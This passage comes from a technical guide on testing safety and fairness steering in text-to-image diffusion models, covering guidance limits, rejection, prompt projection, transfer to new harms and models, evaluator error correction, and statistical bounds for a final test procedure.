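At $s=1$, the classifier recognised about a third of the remaining unsafe images, which still appear because their weight is low but not zero. Raising the scale removes them. The two images the classifier missed have the same weight as the safe ones at every scale, so raising it can't bring the unsafe share below $2/902$.

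The minimum also depends on the prompt. If 90% of the images would be unsafe without guidance, at least $18/118$, or 15%, of the images guided by the same classifier will still be unsafe, however strong the guidance. A safeguard that performs very well on ordinary prompts can therefore fail often on prompts that nearly always lead to prohibited content.

Real guidance doesn't sample from the tilted distribution, so its results will differ from these numbers. It may do worse, because following a classifier's gradient can create images that the classifier wrongly accepts.

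### Stricter means

The simplest alternative to guidance is to generate images normally, run the classifier on each finished image, and discard those that fail. In the example, 902 of every 1,000 images pass, and 2 of those 902 (0.22%) are unsafe. Guidance approaches that rate only at a high scale, while rejection reaches it without distorting any image. Rejection also guarantees that no image the classifier flags will reach the user.

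The system discards the images it rejects, so it needs 1.1 attempts per accepted image when 10% are unsafe, but 8.5 when 90% are. False alarms also deprive users of harmless images. A second classifier with the same miss rate would cut the unsafe images from 2,217 per million to about 44 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but similar classifiers probably miss many of the same images.

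**Projecting onto an allowed set.** *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) changes the prompt before generation starts. The allowed set contains all prompts whose average risk is at most a chosen threshold. Ideally, a prompt in the set stays unchanged, and any other prompt is replaced by the nearest one in the set. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a language model suggests rewrites and ranks them by estimated risk and closeness to the original. The generator makes an image from the best rewrite, and a vision-language model accepts or rejects it. If the image is rejected, the process starts again.

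They also prove that safety always requires some change. If $u$ is the average risk under the original generator and $u'$ is the risk after an intervention, then

$$\text{total variation distance}\ge u-u'.$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. Lowering the risk from 10% to 0.22% therefore requires a distance of at least 9.78 percentage points. Rejection in the example above changes the distribution by 9.8 points, which is almost the minimum. For prompts that are already safe enough, the minimum is zero, so an intervention should not change the distribution.

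SPOT left 97.7% of harmless prompts unchanged, and FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose only from 32.3 to 32.5. SPOT reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 36% to 6%, compared with 19% for SLD in the same test. It took an average of 1.78 attempts per prompt.

The guarantee does not hold for the 3.6% of prompts where no image passed within the allowed number of attempts, because the algorithm then returns the last image anyway. An operator who wants a strict ban should return no image in these cases. Lee and colleagues also stress that accepting one image guarantees nothing about the others that the same prompt could produce. The checking model can also make mistakes.

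Choi and colleagues also use a projection, but they apply it to the predicted noise at each step. The projection keeps their score within the limit at that step but does not guarantee that the finished image is free of the concept.

Fine-tuning or editing the generator's weights can remove a concept without extra work for each image. In tests by Sakurai and colleagues, a fine-tuning method called AdvUnlearn lowered nudity on the four adversarial sets to between 1% and 5%, compared with 5% to 10% for their own method on the same model. But AdvUnlearn's CLIP score on harmless captions was 23.6, compared with 25.3 for their method and 25.9 for the original model. Changing the weights therefore affects harmless images too. The developer also has to repeat the work whenever the policy changes, and has no proof that the concept is gone.

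Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data strictly filtered for sexual content. In the test with country names, Schramowski and colleagues found that it still produced nudity more often than version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). The filtering had not covered the text encoder's training data. Combining filtered data with SLD worked better than either alone.

Filtering the training data can also interfere with steering. SLD works only because the generator has learned what the unwanted content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all of it. A developer mainly worried about people running the model without safeguards might reasonably remove it all.

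### Who controls the sampler

Guidance is part of the sampling code and leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it affects the output only when the operator runs it. A company that hosts a model can apply guidance to every request, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can use a different sampler. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that a user with enough expertise could turn off their guidance, and they suggest fine-tuning the generator to reproduce the steered results.

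Someone running a published model can leave out rejection and prompt projection. Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that withholds inappropriate images, but when Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on Lexica's website, it produced images that this classifier would have blocked. The effects of changing the weights or the training data remain in a published model, although someone with the weights can train them further.

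Whoever runs the sampler decides what counts as prohibited, and users may never find out what that includes. Schramowski and colleagues warn that similar techniques could be used for censorship, and they urge anyone who uses SLD to disclose which content it suppresses.

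## Testing on attributes, harms and models the steering was not tuned on

Most published tests measure steering on the attribute, harm and generator that its developers built it for. After release, users send other prompts, the policy changes and the company replaces the model. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a component was developed under and those it is used under. The noisy and blurred images that a classifier receives during sampling are another example. An operator can create most of these shifts before release and test what fails.

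### Attributes the generator rarely produces

If an attribute appears in a share $p$ of the unsteered images, guidance towards an even split has to multiply its odds by $(1-p)/p$. This factor is about 5 for a share of 16%, 99 for a share of 1%, and 999 for a share of 0.1%. If the share is zero, no factor can produce an even split.

This fits the results of d'Audiffret and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where steering came close to balancing men and women among firefighters but left nurses and receptionists mostly women. In the measurements of version 1.4 that they cite, women made up 1% to 16% of the firefighters, depending on the prompt's wording, but men made up at most 0.2% of the receptionists and none of the nurses. So steering can work for a group the model rarely generates and still fail for one it almost never generates. They trained their adapter on the generator's own pictures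 of these jobs, so its training data contained hardly any male nurses either.

A target can also seem unreachable because its definition differs between the steering and the evaluator. In the same experiments, the prompts used the phrase "a young person", while the evaluator's youngest age band was 0 to 19. A face steered towards "young" will often look about 25, which the evaluator classifies as middle-aged.

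A generator steered towards an attribute it hasn't learned may produce the closest one it has learned. Wang and colleagues steered an ImageNet generator towards four bird species that ImageNet doesn't label. Accuracy was 28.1% for the scarlet macaw and 21.5% for the Lucifer hummingbird, but only 3.9% for the brown-headed cowbird and 2.7% for the fairy tern. ImageNet has general classes for macaws and hummingbirds, which probably helped. Many of the failures still looked like birds, but the evaluator assigned them to other species. Similarly, an operator who steers towards a rarely photographed ethnic group could get images of a similar-looking group, and an evaluator with only broad categories would count them as successes.

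Evaluators can expose this problem by generating about 1,000 unsteered images for each prompt and recording how often the attribute appears. They can then steer the model and plot the share of steered images with the attribute against the unsteered share. The test set should include prompts where the attribute almost never appears. If the steered share levels off below the target as steering strength rises, and the images get worse, the limit is probably in the generator.

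### Steering one attribute and moving another

On CelebA, d'Audiffret and colleagues steered towards an even split of faces with and without eyeglasses. At the strongest setting, the share of faces with glasses rose from about 7% to 39%, but the gender split widened from about 57:43 to 74:26, raising the gender discrepancy from 0.096 to 0.343.

Some of this movement is legitimate. If most people with glasses in the data are men, a batch with more glasses should contain more men. But the correlation can't explain all of it. Suppose that everyone with glasses belonged to the gender that was already more common. Raising the share of glasses to 39%, and changing nothing else, would then bring that gender's share to

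$$0.39\times1+0.61\times\frac{0.568-0.066}{0.934}\approx0.72.$$

This is the largest share that the correlation alone could produce, and the measured share was 74%. The usual pattern in celebrity photographs is closer to a majority of women, with glasses worn only by men. If that were the pattern before steering, the limit would be 63% men. So the steering almost certainly changed some people's gender as well as adding glasses.

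The same calculation can test steering for side effects. An evaluator labels a large unsteered batch for every attribute that matters, including those nobody is steering, and gives more weight to images with the steered attribute until its share matches the steered batch. Any remaining difference between the batches in the other attributes is a side effect. The comparison should use shares, not only the fairness discrepancy, because a change from 57% women to 57% men leaves the discrepancy the same.

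Combinations of attributes need separate results too. When Wang and colleagues steered gender and hair colour together, accuracy averaged 83.3% but ranged from 68.4% for blond men to 98.4% for men who were not blond. Their method beat a training-free method on average, but was less accurate for women who were not blond (86.4% against 92.2%).

Steering will also change some attributes that nobody listed for testing. For the kuvasz, a large white dog, Wang and colleagues compared a simple difference-of-means vector with the direction they had learned. The simple vector reached 6.2% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for the learned direction, and many of the dogs it produced stood in the same profile pose. A table of gender, age and race would not show a change in pose, so someone has to look at the images.

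### A harm that the steering was not built for

A developer may build a safeguard from examples of violence and hate, and later need it to work on sexual content. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, tested this kind of transfer on two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They divided the I2P prompts by type of harm, using six categories as the source (self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence and harassment) and sexual content as the target.

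Their method, SafeDIG, steers with a sparse autoencoder:

1. Rewrite each harmful prompt into a safe one with as few changes as possible, for example by turning a violent scene into a peaceful one with the same layout and style.
2. Run the generator on both prompts and subtract the harmful prompt's activations from the safe one's.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, using only the six source categories.
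4. To adapt to the new harm, freeze the encoder, which turns activations into features, and retrain the decoder, which turns features back into activations. This takes 64 or 256 examples of the new harm, depending on where in the network the method acts, mixed with some from the old categories.
5. During sampling, either pull the activations towards the decoder's output or push them away from the features associated with harm.

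Before training starts, a separate score ranks the possible places to intervene. Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. In the table, "prompts" means the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image.

| Generator | Sexual content: images | Sexual content: prompts | All seven harms: images | All seven harms: prompts |
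|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, unsteered | 16.5% | 44.6% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, SafeDIG | 8.0% | 30.3% | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unsteered | 29.6% | 68.0% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SafeDIG | 16.2% | 44.7% | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG roughly halved the unsafe images on both generators, overall and for the new harm, but by then it had been given examples of that harm. A second experiment on FLUX.1 Dev tested it without those examples. Each cell gives the share of images that were unsafe, then the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image, counting only sexual content.

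| Where the method steers | Six source harms only | With examples of the new harm |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 13.9% / 50.1% | 12.9% / 44.7% |
| Middle blocks, with separate image and text streams | 16.2% / 51.2% | 11.8% / 43.4% |
| Late blocks, with one merged stream | 15.9% / 51.0% | 14.7% / 46.8% |

Without steering, the figures were 16.5% and 44.6%. The steering built on other harms removed few unsafe images and raised the share of prompts that produced at least one, possibly because it made some previously safe prompts produce unsafe images while slightly reducing the number from the worst prompts. I think these results suggest that safety steering transfers poorly to a new harm by itself, and that a few hundred examples help if the method acts in the right place.

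In the late blocks, adapting to the new harm partly undid the protection against the old ones. The share of unsafe images over all seven harms rose from 21.8% to 24.4%, close to the unsteered rate. In the middle blocks, the share fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The middle blocks also did best overall when violence was the held-out harm. In those blocks, the share of unsafe images for violence fell from 23.7% to 17.9%, although the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image hardly changed (52.0% before and 51.5% after).

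The full system did considerably better than steering the middle blocks alone, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from steering. Prompt filtering may account for part of it, because an appendix describes a rule that scores prompts against a list of safety concepts and allows, cleans up or drops them. A version of the system without the autoencoder transfer lowered the overall share of unsafe images to 16.9%.

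A good test of a safeguard is to leave out one category of harm at a time, build the steering on the rest, and test it on the category left out. The results should include performance with no examples of the new harm, because that is how the safeguard will perform when a new harm first appears. After any adaptation, the operator should test the old categories again.

### A different generator

Companies often replace their image generators, and steering settings chosen for the old model may not work on the new one. The best layer to edit can differ even between U-Nets. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reached only 47.4% accuracy by editing at the bottleneck, the usual place, compared with 97.9% one block earlier. On an ImageNet transformer, they chose the blocks and strengths separately for each of four classes, and one of the strengths varied threefold. Accuracy still ranged from 28.5% for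 the kuvasz to 82.4% for tandem bicycles.

A safeguard that reduces unsafe images on one model can increase them on another. Xue and colleagues adapted the prompt filter SAFREE to both of their transformers. It lowered the overall share of unsafe images from 45.7% to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but raised it from 24.7% to 30.1% on FLUX.1 Dev. The rate for self-harm also rose, from 29.0% to 38.1%, even though SAFREE's keyword list covered self-harm, so the increase can't be due to unfamiliar harms. SAFREE's developers didn't make this adaptation, and a better one might exist. But an operator who moves a safeguard to a new model usually has to adapt it without the developers' help too.

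Sometimes the steering code runs on the new model but has no effect. Xue and colleagues check for this by comparing the first few steered and unsteered images, and stop the run if the pixels are identical.

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher, often with fewer sampling steps. If the training compares only their guided predictions, the student can match the teacher while getting both the conditional and the unconditional prediction wrong. *DASH* (2026) points out this problem and therefore trains the student on the conditional and unconditional predictions separately.

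Let $e_+$ be the student's error in the conditional prediction and $e_-$ its error in the unconditional one. The error in the guided prediction is

$$s\,e_+ + (1-s)\,e_-.$$

Suppose that $e_-=0.4$, $e_+=0.3$ and training used $s=4$. The guided error is then $4\times0.3-3\times0.4=0$, so the student appears to have no error. If a user changes the scale, the error becomes 0.2 at $s=2$ and −0.3 at $s=7$. These errors build up because the sampler uses the guided prediction at every step.

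*Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (2026) reports opposing errors of this kind when the teacher's unconditional side received information that the student's did not. The errors appeared only at scales other than the training scale. A drop in quality at a new scale doesn't prove this fault, because the teacher might get worse there too. The right test is to compare the student and the teacher at several scales and look for scales where the student's quality drops more than the teacher's.

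Neither paper studies group shares or prohibited content, and there is little evidence on either in few-step models. Steering may work less well in these models because a four-step sampler can apply it only four times, and each step is so large that the approximations behind classifier guidance become poor. Safe Latent Diffusion and the shifted blank prompt also need separate predictions with and without the prompt, which a model with distilled guidance doesn't normally make. Operators should therefore treat a distilled version as a new model and repeat every test on it.

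### Using an independent evaluator

All of these tests should count attributes or harms with something other than the classifier that did the steering. Suppose a sampler steers 500 of 1,000 images towards "woman" and the other 500 towards "man". The 500 steered towards "man" all show men. Of the 500 steered towards "woman", 400 show women and 100 still show men, but 80 of those 100 have changed in ways that make the steering classifier label them "woman". The steering classifier therefore counts 480 women, or 48% of the batch, which is close to the 50% target, although the true share is 40%.

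Suppose a second classifier recognises 95% of women and mistakes 5% of men for women, and its mistakes are unrelated to the steering. It would count $0.95\times400+0.05\times600=410$ women. It still makes many mistakes, but the steering did not push the sampler towards them at every step.

Using several independent evaluators is better than using one. Wang and colleagues graded their ImageNet images with three networks of different designs and got accuracies of 71.8%, 75.5% and 75.8%. The spread gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the evaluator. It also suggests that their method wasn't exploiting a quirk of one network.

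Using a different network for evaluation isn't always enough, because the evaluation and the steering can still use the same definition of success. d'Audiffret and colleagues compared four ways to make generated faces more varied. One pushed images away from a bank of typical CelebA faces, and the evaluation compared the results with the most unusual faces in CelebA. That method ranked first, but they note that the evaluation favoured it. In later tests, which combined each method with steering for balance and used a different reference set, it no longer had the best balance on either attribute.

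Automatic evaluators also miss harms they were not trained to detect. On another set of harmful prompts, Xue and colleagues found that their two detectors flagged 32.6% of FLUX.1 Dev's images for hate speech, but only 4.4% for financial advice and 2.9% for legal opinions. They warn against taking the low figures as a sign of safety. A nudity detector can't recognise a misleading chart about pensions, so people need to judge a sample of the images in such categories.

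### Correcting a measured share

Even an independent classifier makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $\alpha$ the share of women that the classifier recognises, and $\beta$ the share of men that it labels as women. The measured share $q$ is

$$q=\alpha p+\beta(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\beta}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

If the classifier recognises 95% of women but labels 15% of men as women, a measured share of 50% women means a true share of $(0.50-0.15)/(0.95-0.15)$, or about 44%. A batch that was half women would have a measured share of 55%.

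In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this correction, which they call CLEAM, against hand-labelled images. They collected about 9,000 images from each of two older face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion.

| Generator and classifier | Women, by hand | Women, measured | Women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
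| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person", CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The second row is the most worrying. The VGG-16 classifier recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, which made a generator that produced nearly two women for every man look almost balanced. The better classifier was right about 97% of the time on average, but its estimate was still off by three percentage points. Teo and colleagues point out that several published improvements in fairness were smaller than this error.

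Classifier errors matter most when the discrepancy being measured is small. The gender classifier that d'Audiffret and colleagues used on CelebA-HQ recognises 98.9% of women and 96.8% of men. Without correction, a batch split evenly between women and men would appear to have a discrepancy of about 0.015, almost twice the 0.008 that their method achieved. They corrected for these errors for gender and eyeglasses, but could not for race because the dataset has no race labels from which to calculate the error rates.

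The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the margin by $\alpha-\beta$. With 1,000 images, a measured share of 50% has a margin of about 3.1 points, and the corrected 44% has one of about 3.9. These margins assume the error rates are exact. If the true value of $\beta$ could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the corrected share could range from 47% to 40% before allowing for sampling error. With more than two groups, the operator needs a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for every other group.

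Teo and colleagues calculated the error rates on real photographs and found them close to those on generated images, but their generators were unsteered. In the earlier example, suppose the steering classifier also recognised 95% of women and mislabelled 5% of men on ordinary photographs. The correction would change its count of 48% to 47.8%, not to the true 40%, because its error rates were different on images that the sampler had optimised against it. The same formula would correct the independent classifier's 41% to exactly 40%. An operator should therefore calculate the error rates from a hand-labelled sample of *steered* images, with enough from every group.

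### What zero failures can prove

For a ban, the question is how high the failure rate could be after a clean test. If each image fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003.$$

If none of 1,000 images fails, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 images in a million. The upper limit on the rate after $n$ images with no failures is roughly $3/n$. With 10,000 clean images it falls to 300 in a million, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean images. A single failure in 1,000 images raises the limit to about 0.47%.

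These numbers hold only if the detector finds every failure. If it catches only 80% of unsafe images, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.37% even when it flags none of 1,000 test images.

They also assume independent images, but images from the same prompt are not independent. In the unsteered FLUX.1 Dev results of Xue and colleagues, 24.7% of images were unsafe. If every prompt had failed at that rate, 94% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image in ten. Only 54% did, so some prompts fail often and others almost never. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always fails or never does, ten images from each of 100 prompts provide no more evidence than one image from each, and the limit is 3%. When testing a ban, it is usually better to use more prompts than to generate more images per prompt.

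The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Even if a test on ordinary users' prompts finds no failures, the failure rate could still be high for someone who is looking for prompts that get through, so adversarial prompts need a separate test.

### A test procedure

The order matters here, because later steps depend on numbers from earlier ones.

1. **Write down the requirement.** State the target shares or the banned content, the prompts it covers, and the failure rate that would be acceptable. Use the $3/n$ rule to decide how many images the final test needs. Set the pass mark before seeing any results.
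2. **Measure the unsteered model.** Use several wordings of each prompt. In the hand-labelled Stable Diffusion images of Teo and colleagues, changing "one person" to "a person" raised the share of women from 22.6% to 54.8%. Record every attribute of interest, so that the same images can later reveal side effects.
3. **Check that the steering works at all.** Compare a few steered and unsteered images from the same starting noise. If they are identical, fix the code before going on.
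4. **Calibrate the evaluator.** Choose one that played no part in the steering. Have people label a few hundred steered images from each group or category, and calculate the error rates from those.
5. **Sweep the scale and the number of steps.** Cover the full range that users can select, since group shares drift with the scale. Test a distilled model next to its teacher. Report the worst setting as well as the default.
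6. **Test held-out attributes and harms.** Include attributes that the generator rarely produces, combinations of attributes, and one category of harm at a time that the steering was not built on. Report each separately, because an average can hide a complete failure.
7. **Run harmless prompts.** Compare steered and unsteered images for quality, variety and agreement with the prompt, and count refusals. Include prompts for which a target share would be wrong, such as a named historical setting. Agreement with the prompt isn't enough by itself. Across the places where Xue and colleagues steered FLUX.1 Dev, the CLIP score stayed between 26.2 and 27.8 while the FID ranged from 1.4 to 12.3.
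8. **Run the final test once.** Use new prompts and new starting noise that nobody has used for tuning. Test ordinary and adversarial prompts separately, and report the corrected shares and the upper limits on the failure rate. If the system fails and the developers change it, the next final test needs new prompts again.
9. **Monitor after release.** Have people review a regular random sample of what users actually received, including images that no detector flagged. Reviewing only flagged images reveals false alarms but not misses. A clean sample of 3,000 unflagged images limits the rate of missed failures to about 0.1%. Treat user complaints as a way to find new kinds of failure rather than as an estimate of how common failures are. Repeat the procedure whenever the generator, the sampler, the text encoder or the policy changes.
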